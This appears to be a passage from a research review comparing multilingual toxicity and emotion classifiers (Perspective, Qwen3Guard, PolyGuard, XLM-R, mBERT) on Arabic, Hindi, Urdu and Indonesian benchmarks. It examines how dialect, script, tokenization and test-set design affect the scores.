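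*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) includes an Indonesian test set made from English templates that GPT-3.5 translated and two native speakers then corrected. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with an F1 of 89%, followed by Google's Gemini at 85% and the open model Gemma at 80%. The other nine models scored between 65% and 79%. The sentences are mostly in plain Indonesian, so the results don't show how well the models handle Indonesian mixed with English.

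Ng and colleagues then trained nine open models further on 5,000 labelled Indonesian tweets and repeated the tests. Six of the nine scores fell, one of them from 67% to 56%. Ng and colleagues attribute the drops to the small share of hateful tweets in the training data. Training on real tweets did not reliably improve results on the functional tests, so classifying real tweets and passing functional tests seem to require partly different skills.

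A high score on a functional test is a poor guide to performance on ordinary posts. In *HateDay*, classifiers scored far higher on functional tests than on random tweets. Test sentences are short and clear, and Ng and colleagues kept only those on which all three annotators agreed, while real posts are full of slang, sarcasm and half-finished thoughts. Two thirds of the Indonesian test sentences are hateful, compared with a fraction of a percent of Indonesian tweets. The tests also weight each kind of sentence without regard to how often people write it.

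A low score is more informative than a high one. A classifier that flags "I don't hate Muslims" has a real fault, although the test doesn't measure how many posts that fault affects.

### Safety models as replacements for Perspective

With Perspective about to close, many developers will look to open safety models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers designed them mainly to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. *PolyGuard* (2025) covers 17 languages. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents models for 119 languages and dialects.

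The Qwen team compared its models with others on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that people adapted from English into other languages. The prompts are closer to native writing than machine translations are, though much of their content comes from English. The table gives the F1 score for harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which users can count as either unsafe or safe.

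| Model | English | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), controversial counted as unsafe | 92.1% | 88.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), controversial counted as safe | 74.8% | 43.5% | 54.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.2% | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 76.1% | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 17.3% | 41.5% |
| NemoGuard | 95.4% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

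NemoGuard has the highest English score in the table but would be nearly useless in Arabic, so a company that chose a classifier on English results alone could easily pick the wrong one.

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. When users count "controversial" as safe, the F1 drops by 17 points in English and by 45 in Arabic. The model must therefore put a much larger share of toxic Arabic prompts in this middle category. A platform that removed only "unsafe" posts would leave up far more toxic text in Arabic than in English, even though it applied the same rule to both. Counting "controversial" as unsafe narrows the gap but risks more wrongful removals.

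Llama Guard 4 scores low even in English, where it does worse than in Arabic. The most likely reason is that its definition of harmful content differs from RTP-LX's. Its categories cover dangerous content such as violent crime, so it may not flag a rude prompt that RTP-LX counts as harmful. A low score can therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than poor performance in the language.

Classifiers now seem to judge chatbot answers about as well in Arabic as in English. On PolyGuard's test of answers, Qwen3Guard's 4B version scored 79% in both languages, and PolyGuard scored 77% in Arabic and 78% in English. But *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety models in Polish, notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine-translated data. Translation software usually produces standard Arabic, which is not what most people write in comment sections. The Qwen team also machine-translated much of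 its training material, so its model was trained on the same kind of text.

Official support for a language is not evidence that a classifier is accurate in it. Qwen3Guard supports Hindi and Urdu, but the main results include them only in averages, such as the 83.9% for 30 smaller languages on RTP-LX, which could conceal a very poor result in one language. Llama Guard officially supports Hindi but none of the other three languages, and these comparisons contain no Hindi score for it.

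Researchers have begun to depend on these models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models that covers dialects, uses the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. If Qwen3Guard misjudges text in a dialect, a chatbot could appear safer or more dangerous than it is.

Companies also sell access to their own moderation models. *PolyGuard* reports results as good as or better than those of proprietary detectors across several benchmarks, but this doesn't show how well any commercial service handles a particular language. Buyers should ask for results in each language they need and find out where the test texts came from.

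### General language models with written instructions

A general language model can follow a written moderation policy without further training. This makes it attractive for Urdu, which Perspective never supported. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five models a short instruction to classify about 4,500 texts as hateful, offensive or normal. The texts came from five Urdu datasets, three in Urdu script and two in Latin letters. Each model classified the original text, translated it into English and then classified its own translation.

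| Model | Label changed after translation | Harmful in English, normal in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues interpret the last column as harm that the models miss in Urdu. That is plausible, but a translation can also be harsher than the original, in which case the Urdu label was right. In a check on 125 texts, 12% to 15% of labels changed with Google Translate, compared with 19% to 25% with an open translation model, so the choice of translation software matters.

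Missed harm is also only a small part of the inconsistency. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of texts, but only 2.4% went from normal in Urdu to harmful in English. The rest went from harmful in Urdu to normal in English or switched between "hateful" and "offensive". So the study shows that these models apply their instructions unevenly, but not that they are generally too lenient in Urdu.

Comparing the models' results with the human labels would help settle the matter, but the labels may also be unreliable. Annotators had marked as hateful 1,216 texts that all five models classified as normal in the original language. One such text, from a pilot run, defended a religious minority. Kara-Isitt and colleagues have not reviewed the others by hand, so nobody knows how many are model errors and how many are dataset errors. All five models have since been superseded, so their error rates shouldn't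 be applied to current ones.

Urdu receives little attention from researchers in this field. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from the first nine editions of the main workshop on online abuse. They found six to eight papers on Hindi, four or five on Arabic and none on Urdu.

### Why scores from different test sets do not rank languages

The trained Aya model has an F1 of 88% in Urdu, while IndoBERTweet has 72% in Indonesian. This doesn't show that toxicity is easier to detect in Urdu, because the models and test sets differ. Half of the Urdu texts are toxic, and a word list determined some of the Urdu labels. The Indonesian set contains many election posts about minorities, on which even trained annotators disagreed. Aya's slightly higher score in Urdu than in Hindi is just as hard to interpret, because the two sets contain different texts labelled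 by different people.

Building a test set by keyword search distorts the results in two directions. The search leaves out hateful posts that don't contain the keywords, so a classifier that relies on those keywords will seem to miss less hate than it does. The harmless posts in the set also contain the keywords, which makes them harder to classify correctly than typical harmless posts. The classifier may therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless posts on a real platform than in the test.

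Keywords also affect estimates of how common hate speech is. Susanto and colleagues cite a tenfold rise in the share of hate speech in Indonesia within two years. The figures come from two monitoring projects, and some of the rise may be because the later one seems to have concentrated on posts that mention vulnerable groups.

Even within a single set, the share of hateful tweets can vary widely with the definition of hate speech. In the 2019 Indonesian collection, 42% of tweets are labelled as hate speech. Ng and colleagues used 10,535 of those tweets for training and counted only 14% as hateful, probably because they required an attack on a protected group. *Improving Indonesian Text Classification Using Multilingual Language Model* (2020) used a broader category, merging hate speech and abuse so that the tweets could be combined with Jigsaw's English comments, which had different labels.

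Functional tests come closest to a fair comparison between languages because they cover the same kinds of sentence in each. But in *Multilingual HateCheck*, native speakers adapted the insults and targeted groups to each language. Its Arabic is in Arabic script and its Hindi is in Latin letters, so a difference in a classifier's performance on the two could also come from the script.

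## Benchmarks of multilingual emotion models

Most multilingual emotion classifiers are versions of mBERT or XLM-R with further training on emotion labels.

In *XLM-EMO*, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022) built a multilingual emotion model from XLM-R. They combined existing datasets in 19 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Hindi but not Urdu, and kept only the texts labelled with joy, anger, fear or sadness. Their best model reached an average macro F1 of 0.86. When they left Arabic out of the training data to test zero-shot transfer, the model scored 0.81 on Arabic tweets, compared with 0.91 for a model trained only on Arabic.

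These scores are high partly because the test was easy. Every text expressed one of the four emotions, while many real comments express none. The test sets were also small, because Bianchi and colleagues held back only 5% of the data for testing, which is about 100 texts in Hindi. The Hindi texts were translations. They left out a dataset of Hindi in Latin letters, partly because XLM-R's training data contained little of it. On Italian, English and Spanish posts from other datasets, the model's macro F1 fell to between 0.62 and 0.73.

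An earlier test of mBERT on Facebook posts had much lower scores. For *Universal Joy*, Lamprinidis, Bianchi and colleagues (2021) collected more than 530,000 public posts in 18 languages. Writers had tagged their own posts with a feeling, so the labels are closer to what writers say they feel than to what readers perceive. The researchers grouped the tags into anger, anticipation, fear, joy and sadness, and trained mBERT on the languages with the most posts. Its zero-shot macro F1 was at most 0.30 in Hindi and 0.36 in Indonesian. Simple word-count models trained on posts in each language scored higher, with 0.36 in Hindi and 0.40 in Indonesian.

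A program that assigned all five emotions to every post would have a macro F1 of about 0.31 in Hindi and 0.30 in Indonesian. mBERT did no better than this in Hindi and only slightly better in Indonesian. The comparison is harsh, though, because fear counts for a fifth of the macro F1 and only 8 of the 1,823 Hindi posts carry that label.

Structural differences between languages may explain some of the difficulty. In *How Language-Dependent is Emotion Detection?*, De Bruyne, Singh and colleagues found evidence that an mBERT emotion model relies on language-specific information when the languages are structurally very different. Training a model to detect anger in English may therefore be of limited use for detecting it in Hindi or Indonesian.

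### BRIGHTER and the SemEval competition

*BRIGHTER*, a collection of nearly 100,000 texts labeled for six perceived emotions, allows a broader test. It includes texts in Hindi, Indonesian, Algerian Arabic and Moroccan Arabic, but none in Urdu.

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used these texts and added four Ethiopian languages. More than 700 people took part. In one track, teams could train on texts in the test language, while in another they could use labelled texts only from other languages.

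The table combines macro F1 scores from both papers. RemBERT is a later multilingual model of the same kind as mBERT, and Qwen2.5 is a large language model that received eight labelled examples with each question. Indonesian has no training set, so some of its cells are empty.

| System | Hindi | Indonesian | Algerian Arabic | Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the text | about 25% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
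| mBERT, trained on other languages | 37% | 27% | 31% | 25% |
| XLM-R, trained on other languages | 70% | 25% | 36% | 34% |
| RemBERT, trained on other languages | 14% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| mBERT, trained on the language | 54% | – | 42% | 37% |
| XLM-R, trained on the language | 34% | – | 32% | 41% |
| RemBERT, trained on the language | 86% | – | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 80% | 57% | 38% | 53% |
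| Best competition entry, trained on other languages | 92% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Best competition entry, trained on the language | 93% | – | 67% | 63% |

In Algerian Arabic, mBERT did worse than a program that ignores the text, even after training on Algerian sentences. In Indonesian, mBERT and XLM-R were barely better than such a program. Researchers who use an emotion classifier built on either model therefore need evidence that it works on their own texts.

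Some of the figures are odd. XLM-R scored 70% in Hindi without any Hindi training data but only 34% with it, while RemBERT rose from 14% to 86%. XLM-R may have dropped because it got less training with the Hindi data. Each model went through its training texts only twice, and there were 2,556 texts in Hindi but about 23,000 in the related languages. RemBERT also trained on those 23,000 texts before scoring 14%, so that score is more likely the result of a failed training run than of anything particular to Hindi. Each of the five multilingual models has the same Romanian score with and without Romanian training data, which suggests a copying error.

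The winning entries used larger models. In the track that allowed training on the target language, the team with the best results for Algerian and Moroccan Arabic combined the answers of five language models, including GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

*Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin, 2025) describes a system that finds labelled examples similar to each text, shows them to several language models and combines the models' answers, without training any model. It reached a macro F1 of 87% in Hindi, 52% in Algerian and 37% in Moroccan. It had scored 68% on the 100 Algerian texts that the researchers used to choose the best settings. The drop to 52% on the 902 test texts shows how much a small sample can overstate a system's performance, especially when developers use that sample to choose between versions.

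### Why Hindi scores highest

The Hindi scores are probably high more because of the texts than because of the language. Muhammad and colleagues asked annotators to write emotional sentences on a given topic, such as family, and added a few hundred sentences from ChatGPT to the Hindi and Marathi sets. People who set out to write an angry sentence are likely to make the anger obvious. In the Hindi test set, 77% of the sentences express exactly one emotion and 6% express several.

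The Algerian sentences come from a translation of Mohammed Dib's novel *La Grande Maison*; 28% are labelled with one emotion and 45% with several. A sentence from a novel may depend on events a page earlier, context that the annotators and models may not have had. The Moroccan texts come from news and social media. The Indonesian texts are YouTube comments, so they are closest to what a moderator reads, but there are only 1,007 of them.

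The baseline is also higher in Algerian, where a program that ignores the text scores 45%, compared with about 25% in the other three, because Algerian sentences tend to carry more emotions. An F1 of 50% would therefore be a modest result in Algerian but a much better one in Indonesian.

The zero-shot scores also depend on how much labelled text the other languages in the same family have. For Hindi, Muhammad and colleagues had 23,000 texts in languages such as English, Russian and Marathi. For Indonesian, they had only 924 texts in Sundanese, because Javanese, the only other related language in the collection, has no training set either. XLM-R scored 70% in Hindi and 25% in Indonesian, but it had far more related training text for Hindi. The Hindi test may also have been easier because some of the Marathi sentences are translations of Hindi ones. If any of the originals were in the Hindi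 test set, the models had effectively been trained on them.

Which language scores higher depends on the model. Qwen2.5 scored 57% in Indonesian and 38% in Algerian Arabic, while Llama 3.3, another large language model, scored 39% in Indonesian and 56% in Algerian Arabic. A researcher who tested only one of these models could conclude that emotion is much harder to detect in one language than in the other.

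### Missing insults and missing intensity

Before annotation, Muhammad and colleagues removed texts with excessive expletives or dehumanising language, which are the comments moderators care about most. The best Indonesian score, 67%, therefore applies to YouTube comments without the worst abuse. The benchmark cannot show whether emotion classifiers would do better or worse on abusive comments. They might do better because open fury is easy to recognise, or they might do worse, for instance by treating all swearing as anger when people also swear out of joy or surprise.

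The collection is also of little use for studying how angry people are. It has intensity scores for only ten languages, because most of a language's texts had to have at least five annotators. Algerian Arabic qualified, but Hindi, Indonesian and Moroccan Arabic did not. mBERT's intensity scores for Algerian Arabic had almost no correlation with the annotators' scores (0.01), while the best competition entry reached 0.65. Studying whether comments become angrier over a conversation would require new labels in Hindi, Indonesian and Moroccan Arabic.

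### Synthetic training data, and the gap in Urdu

Some developers get around the shortage of labelled text by generating it. Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, generated 50,000 texts in each of 23 languages, including Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi. Borisov asked for situations and idioms that suit each culture. At least a tenth of the Arabic, Urdu and Hindi texts are in Latin letters. Each text has one or more of 11 labels, which include contempt, frustration and gratitude.

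The largest version of XLM-R, trained on this material, reached a micro F1 of 0.87 on other synthetic texts from the same source. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all emotions before computing the score, so common emotions count for more than rare ones. The model's micro F1 was 0.50 on Arabic tweets with human labels. mBERT's score fell from 0.82 on the synthetic texts to 0.39 on the tweets. These Arabic scores cover only emotions that have the same name in both sets of labels. When Borisov mapped the remaining labels onto the nearest category, XLM-R's score dropped to 0.42.

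The human-labelled tests also covered English and Spanish, and the model scored below 0.54 in both. English has by far the most text for training language models, so the drop probably comes mainly from the difference between synthetic and real text, not from a weakness in Arabic. Synthetic texts tend to be longer and wordier than tweets, as Borisov acknowledges, and no one formally checked their labels by hand.

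Borisov attributes much of the gap between this model and English-only classifiers to how each turns scores into labels. The English-only classifiers always choose exactly one emotion, which suits a test where most texts have one. But the labelling method cannot explain the whole drop from synthetic to real text, because AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.99 on the synthetic texts to 0.86 on the Arabic tweets.

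The model's only test in Hindi, Indonesian and Urdu used 500 synthetic texts per language. The scores measure how well it classifies generated text, and an angry Urdu comment produced by a generator may differ from what Urdu speakers consider angry. This matters most for Urdu because *XLM-EMO*, *Universal Joy*, *BRIGHTER* and the SemEval competition all omit it. Until researchers test the model on Urdu comments labelled by Urdu speakers, its Urdu output is weak evidence of how people feel, or even of how they come across to others. The Hindi benchmark results are a poor substitute because Urdu has a different script and the Hindi sentences were unlike ordinary comments.

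### Whether emotion labels carry over between cultures

De Bruyne (2023) argues in *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection* that multilingual models may be the wrong solution for languages with little data, because cultures differ in how they divide up emotions and put them into words. A model that treats "anger" as the same everywhere would miss those differences.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, looked for this problem inside XLM-R. The model represents each phrase as a point in a space with many dimensions. They measured the distances between phrases for 271 emotions, such as "I feel joy", in XLM-R and in models each trained on a single language. If the distances in two models are strongly correlated, the models arrange the emotions similarly.

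XLM-R arranged English emotions much as an English-only model did, with an average correlation of 0.76. The same comparison with single-language models for Spanish, Chinese and Japanese gave averages of only 0.32 to 0.38. The arrangements in these languages were also closer to the English one in XLM-R than in the single-language models. For example, the correlation between the English-only and Japanese-only models was 0.06, but between English and Japanese phrases within XLM-R it was 0.49.

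This is good evidence that XLM-R's representations lean towards English, but it doesn't show that the model mislabels emotions as a result. Havaldar and colleagues point out that the single-language models learned from different collections of text, so some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with culture. The researchers also started with an English list of emotions and machine-translated it into the other languages. Zero-shot transfer also requires some similarity between languages. A follow-up test on pride and shame, which Americans and Japanese people express differently, was inconclusive. The study did not cover Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu or Hindi.

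In *CULEMO*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested cultural differences more directly. They wrote 400 questions about everyday situations and had people in the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico answer each with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. At least five people per country answered in their own language, which was Arabic in the UAE and Hindi in India. The majority answer became the country's label for that question.

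One question is how you would feel if someone insulted someone's religion. The label is anger in the UAE, Ethiopia and Mexico, but neutral in India, the United States and Germany. GPT-4 answered anger for all six countries, even when the question included the country's name. Suppose 5% of news stories in both the UAE and India were about such insults, and a researcher used a model that gave the same answers to estimate how people react to the news. The model would predict anger at those stories in both countries, but the annotators' label for India is neutral. Judged by that label, the model would overstate the share of stories that anger people in India by 5 percentage points.

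Answers from five people are too few to conclude that Indians don't mind insults to religion, because another five Indians might have chosen anger. Belay and colleagues compare the majority labels of different countries, but separating culture from chance also requires knowing how often two groups from the same country agree.

Their comparison also needs care because the countries used the neutral label at very different rates. Any two countries had the same label for between 29% and 55% of the questions. Germany and the UAE were among the pairs that agreed most, at 55%, but 87% of the German labels and 58% of the UAE labels are neutral, so about half would match even if the answers were unrelated. The best model's accuracy for Germany was 72%, below the 87% that always answering "neutral" would score. For India, no model did better than 41%.

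According to the paper's text, naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points. The tables show 41% without the country and 40% with it, so the claim is probably a mistake.

The study's larger limitation for classifiers of online comments is that its questions ask what people would feel in a situation, whereas *BRIGHTER* asks what emotion a speaker seems to express. An Indian reader who would feel nothing on hearing of the insult may still recognise anger in a comment about it. The study therefore supports caution about predicting reactions across cultures, but is weaker evidence that people read the emotion in a text differently.

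The competition results suggest that much of what a model learns from emotion labels in one language carries over to others. The best entry trained without any Hindi labels scored 92% in Hindi, one point below the best entry trained with them, and in Moroccan Arabic the two approaches were equal. This is evidence against the strongest version of the cultural objection, that labels from one language are useless in another. But the language models behind these entries had probably been trained on plenty of Hindi and Arabic text before the emotion training. The six emotion categories are also broad, so they can hide differences that a speaker would notice, such as the difference between irritation and wounded pride.

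### How confused emotions distort a link with toxicity

Mistaking one emotion for another matters in studies of which emotions accompany toxic comments. Suppose that, in some language, 40% of 1,000 angry comments and 5% of 1,000 sad comments are toxic. A classifier mislabels 30% of each group as the other, regardless of toxicity. The comments it labels angry then include 700 angry and 300 sad ones, and 29.5% of them are toxic. Of those it labels sad, 15.5% are toxic.

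The classifier's errors reduce the measured gap to 14 percentage points, when the true gap is 35. If the classifier makes no such errors on the same comments in another language, the researcher will wrongly conclude that anger is more closely linked to toxicity in that language.

The bias can also exaggerate the link between anger and toxicity. Suppose the classifier treats insults as a sign of anger, so it labels every toxic comment angry, including the 50 that are really sad. It also mislabels 30% of the polite angry comments as sad. Now 52% of the comments labelled angry are toxic and none of those labelled sad are, so the gap has grown from 35 points to 52. If the toxicity scores come from a classifier that also reacts to rude words, friendly swearing will count as both angry and toxic, which strengthens the false link further.

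If a classifier confuses disgust with anger, a researcher using it can underestimate how many toxic comments express disgust. Suppose there are also 500 disgusted comments, of which 300 are toxic, and the classifier labels half of them as angry. Leaving the sad comments aside, 300 of the 700 toxic comments express disgust, or 43%, but the researcher will find only 150, or 21%. The researcher may then overlook disgust in a language where it is common in attacks on minorities.

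The benchmarks give some reason to expect such errors. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, translated the competition texts into English and trained a classifier on the translations. Its F1 in Algerian Arabic was 0.52 for anger and 0.38 for disgust, and in Moroccan Arabic 0.58 and 0.33. In Hindi, the two scores were closer, at 0.83 and 0.77. These scores do not show which emotion the classifier chose when it missed disgust. That requires a confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier gives each label to texts of each true emotion.

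Some of the confusion may begin with the annotators. The *BRIGHTER* guidelines list "offended" as a form of anger but define disgust as a reaction to something offensive or unpleasant, so a comment by someone who takes offence could fit either. Muhammad and colleagues also told the Algerian annotators that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. A classifier that returns only the most likely emotion has to leave out any others. This would happen far more often with the Algerian texts, 45% of which carry several emotions, than with the Hindi texts, 6% of which do. Anger could then look rarer in Algerian Arabic only because it is more often mixed with other emotions.

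## Experiments on why errors differ between languages

"Jaga cocotmu!" means roughly "Watch your mouth!" The sentence is mostly Indonesian, but *cocot* is a coarse Javanese word for mouth, so it is much ruder than the same warning with the ordinary Indonesian word, *mulut*. A classifier could underrate its toxicity if the model was trained on little Javanese or splits *cocot* into meaningless pieces. The same could happen if the labelled examples don't contain the word or the raters didn't know it. Translating the comment into English before scoring it will probably produce the milder "Watch your mouth!"

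Researchers have used controlled experiments to isolate three causes of these differences: the text a model was trained on, how it splits words, and translation. The evidence on dialect, labelled examples and raters is less direct. Most of the experiments on the first two causes used tasks other than toxicity detection, so extending their results to toxicity scores is an inference.

### How much text the model has read

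mBERT was pretrained on unlabelled text from Wikipedia, whose language editions differ enormously in size. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) trained mBERT to find names in text and compared it with an older method that uses no pretrained language model.

| Language | Size of Wikipedia file | F1, mBERT | F1, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 GB | 84.6% | 91.8% |
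| Arabic | 0.7 to 1.4 GB | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Indonesian | 0.35 to 0.7 GB | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Hindi | 0.09 to 0.18 GB | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| Urdu | 0.09 to 0.18 GB | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Javanese | 0.02 to 0.04 GB | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| Sundanese | 0.01 to 0.02 GB | 67.2% | 72.7% |

The test texts differ between languages, so only the two scores within a row can be compared. mBERT roughly matched or beat the older method in Arabic, Indonesian, Hindi and Urdu, but did clearly worse in Javanese and Sundanese. A shortage of text is therefore a better explanation for errors on Indonesian comments that mix in Javanese or Sundanese than for errors on plain Indonesian. The task was easier than classifying comments, because the test texts came from Wikipedia, which mBERT had already been trained on.

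Languages with small Wikipedias also had fewer labelled examples in this test, so the table alone cannot show that pretraining text is the cause. Wu and Dredze trained new models to test whether mBERT is weak in Mongolian because it shares its capacity with a hundred other languages. A model trained only on Mongolian did worse than mBERT, with an F1 of 59% at best against 65%. Adding Dutch to a model for Afrikaans, a close relative, raised its score from 90.9% to 91.9%. So other languages seem to help, and the main problem is too little text. But each new model had only about 20 hours of training on one graphics card, and the Afrikaans model was still improving when training stopped, so the comparison favours mBERT.

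Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *mmBERT*, where they built a successor to XLM-R. They trained one model on up to 110 languages and then finished its training in different ways. When the last phase covered 1,833 languages instead of 110, the model's F1 at answering questions about a text was 12.1 points higher in Tigrinya and 15.4 points higher in Faroese, two languages absent from its earlier training data.

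How well a model learns a language depends more on the amount of text in that language than on its share of the training data. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 languages. With the total amount of text fixed, the models got worse at predicting text in the other languages once English exceeded about 40% of the total. But adding English without reducing the other text hardly worsened those predictions, even when English reached 60%. A company that wants a better Urdu model therefore needs more Urdu text, and cutting the English would achieve little by itself.

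A model that is weaker in a language is less able to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Whether it mostly misses toxic comments or mostly flags harmless ones depends on the threshold. For Perspective, Lees and colleagues sampled the public half of the pretraining text equally across languages but left the private comments in their natural proportions. They do not report how many of those 4.6 billion comments are in Indonesian, Arabic or Hindi.

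### How the model splits words

Most language models read text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by merging letters that often occur together in the training text, so common English words each get their own token, while a Hindi word may be split into several.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared token counts across languages, using 997 sentences that people had translated into many languages. It divided the number of tokens in each sentence by the number in its English version, a ratio proposed by Petrov and colleagues in 2023. With mBERT's vocabulary, the ratio is 1.78 for Hindi and 1.72 for Urdu. With the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it is 4.83 for Hindi and 4.43 for Urdu, but with GPT-4o's it falls to 1.59 and 1.68. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026)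 found a similar improvement for Arabic, although every language it tested still needs more tokens than English.

A higher ratio makes a model slower and more expensive to run, but doesn't prove that the model makes more mistakes. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* by training pairs of models on the same text, one with mBERT's vocabulary and the other with a vocabulary built for the language. The language's own vocabulary gave better results in 38 of 48 comparisons, which included Arabic and Indonesian. This is good evidence that splitting words poorly causes errors.

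Word splitting doesn't explain every gap. mBERT splits Arabic words much more than an Arabic-only model does, but splits Indonesian words about as much as an Indonesian-only model. If splitting were the main problem, mBERT should trail further behind in Arabic, but at telling positive reviews from negative ones, it trailed by 0.5 points in Arabic and 4.6 points in Indonesian. The Indonesian-only model was trained on more Indonesian text than mBERT was, which may explain the larger gap.

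A low token count can be worse than a high one, because a vocabulary that lacks a script may replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that one Brazilian model loses up to half of a text in non-Latin scripts this way. This probably also happens to mBERT in Amharic, which has its own script. Churchill and Skiena's ratio for mBERT is only 0.71 in Amharic, which would make the language more compact than English. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (Belay, Gete and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 27% for mBERT on emotions in Amharic, against 64% for XLM-R, and no correlation between mBERT's intensity scores and the annotators'. Anyone planning to use an older model on an unusual script should first check how much of the text turns into unknown tokens.

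### How much text fits into 512 bytes

Perspective's newer model reads bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary, so it has no unknown tokens. But *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) notes that the number of bytes needed for the same content also differs between languages. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Urdu letter two, and a Devanagari letter or vowel sign three.

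Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on text sequences of at most 512 bytes, enough for about 512 Latin letters, 256 Arabic letters or 170 Devanagari letters. These letter counts are calculated from the pretraining length, and the live service may have a different limit.

Counting letters overstates the gap slightly, because scripts differ in which vowels they write. The sentence "You are crazy" is the same in spoken Hindi and Urdu, and people write it in three ways:

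| Script | Sentence | Letters and vowel signs | Bytes, with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | tum pagal ho | 10 | 12 |
| Urdu | تم پاگل ہو | 8 | 18 |
| Devanagari | तुम पागल हो | 9 | 29 |

If the service cut off comments at 512 bytes, it would process only about the first 40 words of a Hindi comment and miss any insult after that. This would lower its sensitivity for long Hindi comments but not short ones. The limit of 501 characters that Hartmann and colleagues report would affect the scripts more equally. But 501 Devanagari characters take up about 1,500 bytes, three times the length of the longest sequences used in pretraining, and models often do worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. While the service is running, a researcher can find the limit by moving an insult further along a long, harmless Hindi comment until the score drops.

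During pretraining, the model also had to fill in less text at a time in Hindi. The gaps averaged 20 bytes, which is a short phrase in English but only one or two words in Devanagari. Lees and colleagues did not test whether this matters.

### Dialect, script and mixed languages

People rarely write comments in the standard language of Wikipedia. Each of the four languages has its own version of this problem:

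- **Arabic:** "What do you want?" is *mādhā turīd?* in the written standard and *ʿāyiz ēh?* in Egypt. The two have no word in common. In Latin letters, an Egyptian might write "3ayez eh?", with a 3 for an Arabic letter that English lacks.
- **Urdu:** "Tum pagal ho" has no letters in common with the same sentence in Urdu script. Latin spelling is also not fixed, so other writers put "paagal" or "ho" with extra letters.
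- **Hindi:** "Yeh movie bakwas hai, don't waste your money" means "This film is rubbish, don't waste your money." A model that knows only the English half would miss the rude word.
- **Indonesian:** Besides Javanese words such as *cocot*, comments may contain Sundanese ones. "Goblog sia!" means "You idiot!", and *sia* is such a coarse word for "you" that it is an insult by itself.

The effect of script on how text is split into tokens is well established. Churchill and Skiena's data include Tamasheq, a Saharan language, in both its traditional script and Latin letters, and the same content takes far fewer tokens in Latin letters. But fewer tokens don't make a text easier for a model to interpret. Roman Urdu splits into few tokens because it uses English letters, and a model may still fail to interpret them correctly.

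Reading bytes probably helps with irregular spelling. Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a". Every classifier got worse, but Perspective's new type of model outperformed the others at every level of substitution. This suggests that it should also handle spelling variants such as "paagal" and "pagal" better, though the test covered only English and its misspellings were artificial.

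Perspective requires users to declare one language for each comment, even if the comment mixes two. At the 2021 launch, it sent comments in all the newly supported languages to the same model, so declaring a comment as Hindi or Hinglish should have made no difference to its score. Comments declared as English went to an older model, so an automatic language detector that mistook Hinglish for English could change the score.

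The link between unfamiliar wording and higher error rates in Arabic dialects is mostly an inference. To test it directly, researchers could write the same insults in standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, have speakers confirm that they are equally rude, and compare the classifier's scores.

### Sentiment reversals in Bengali

The closest test of this kind for South Asia used Bengali. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations to four classifiers that label text as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a reversal when a classifier labelled one version positive and the other negative.

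| Classifier | Pairs reversed | Average English score minus Bengali score | Extra disagreement on formal Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | +0.057 | 8% |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | +0.002 | 48% |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | +0.106 | 57% |
| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | −0.066 | 20% |

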